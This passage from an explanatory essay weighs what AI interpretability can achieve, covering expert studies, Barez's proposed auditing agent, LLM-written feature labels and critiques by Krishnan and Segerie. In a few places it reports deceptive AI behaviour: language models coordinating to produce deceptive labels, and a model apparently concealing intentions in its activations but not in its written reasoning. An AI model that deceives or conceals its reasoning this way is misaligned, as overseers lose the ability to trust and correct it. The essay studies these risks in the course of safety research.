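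More recent work with experts has had mixed results. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. It also cites cases where experts benefited. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. Prenosil and colleagues combined GPT-4 with written rules for extracting clinical data, which let radiologists use it with confidence while keeping oversight. The chess result is stronger evidence of understanding, because a grandmaster who has learned a concept can apply it to new positions, while confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

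### Letting AI systems do the reading

No group of people could read 34 million features, so researchers increasingly give the work to language models. These models can also fail to follow up good evidence, as the agent in *AuditBench* did. But they could look at every feature and explain what they found to people who know nothing about neural networks.

Barez proposes such a system in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford. In one example, a family doctor enters a patient's symptoms, a medical model suggests iron deficiency, and the doctor asks why. The system examines the model's internals and reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a small group in which the condition presents differently, and replies that the assumption doesn't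 apply.

An AI agent then turns her remark into a change in the model:

1. It translates the remark into a hypothesis about which internal components hold the faulty assumption.
2. It searches for the features or neurons responsible.
3. It tries several ways of editing them and predicts the side effects of each.
4. It makes the least damaging edit permanent, so that later patients from the group benefit too.
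5. It checks the result and reports back. The model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

Barez would judge the explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether experts like them. That test would have exposed the problem with the apartment formula. But the system is a proposal, and each of its steps is a research problem. Even if each of the first four steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of corrections would contain a mistake that the last step would have to catch.

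The doctor has to trust that the explanation is faithful, that the agent understood her, that the edit did what the agent reports, and that its tests would have revealed any harm. Patients also have to trust the doctor. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system reports that the model gave too little weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. A doctor who accepted the hint about jet lag could make the model worse for every similar patient, even if the agent made her correction perfectly.

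If language models both write and grade the explanations, they may share a mistake that no person sees. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, and they cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. To reduce these risks, they have models from three companies write labels separately and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Because the models may still share biases, Kim and colleagues also use the three scores as a check and give experts tools for choosing which features to inspect.

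A newer kind of AI reader, the natural language autoencoder, has a built-in check. One copy of a model describes a set of activations in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activations. Similarly, a warehouse can use a tracking number to find the right parcel without learning what is inside. Researchers still have to alter the activations to learn whether a description is right about what they do.

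### Doing without interpretability

If labels are unreliable and readers make mistakes, people might do better to pursue their aims directly. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is usually a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there are often other ways to reach that goal. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring model discriminates can compare its decisions on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

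Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a sharper version of the objection, claiming that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without. He thinks a company that discovered deception in one of its models would most likely have done so with ordinary prompts. He also points out that researchers tend to explain a phenomenon after behavioural tests have revealed it. For example, they learned from such tests that language models suddenly become able to copy sequences during training, and later linked this ability to particular attention heads.

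Segerie especially doubts that inspectors could make a model safe by searching its features for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would use them or to one that warns people about them. The abilities that worry him, such as hacking or manipulating people, are made up of many harmless parts. Knowing the date and what users want could help a model deceive, but a model without that knowledge would also be less useful. He would rather researchers attack models with hostile inputs, check their answers for consistency, and study small models they have deliberately made deceptive.

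He admits that he errs on the side of strong claims, and he makes exceptions. One is finding a system's goal and replacing it, as in the maze network, which he considers promising. The evidence since 2023 is mixed. The best tools in *AuditBench* only wrote prompts, as he would have expected, but Anthropic reportedly found signs of concealment in Mythos Preview's activations that were absent from its written reasoning.

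### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues accept much of the criticism and propose a standard for answering it. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions that they would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose outside interpretability. They grade research on how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. A vague claim that the work could help with safety scores low on both, while a precise edit that measurably reduces a model's errors scores high.

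Interpretability methods have to be compared with ordinary methods, but Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare them only with each other. A new way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, for example, should work better than a well-written prompt and a little fine-tuning, without damaging the model's other abilities. When a method is meant to help people decide, the test should measure the decisions they make with it. The apartment formula failed by this standard, even though everyone who saw it could read it.

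Much current interpretability research would struggle to show that it is actionable. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, defends curiosity-driven research because people can't yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such research has value, and they don't ask every paper to show an immediate benefit.

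Their standard is hardest to apply to the use many safety researchers care about most, which is inspecting models to prevent disasters. An engineer can count the wrong prices or diagnoses an explanation prevents, but not the disasters an inspection prevents if no model has yet tried to cause one. Researchers can compare inspectors with access to a model's internals to equally skilled inspectors without it, but only on planted faults, as in the auditing games. Orgad and colleagues still argue that behavioural tests can't fully establish alignment, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. That is a reason to want interpretability, but it isn't evidence that any current method can do what behavioural tests can't.
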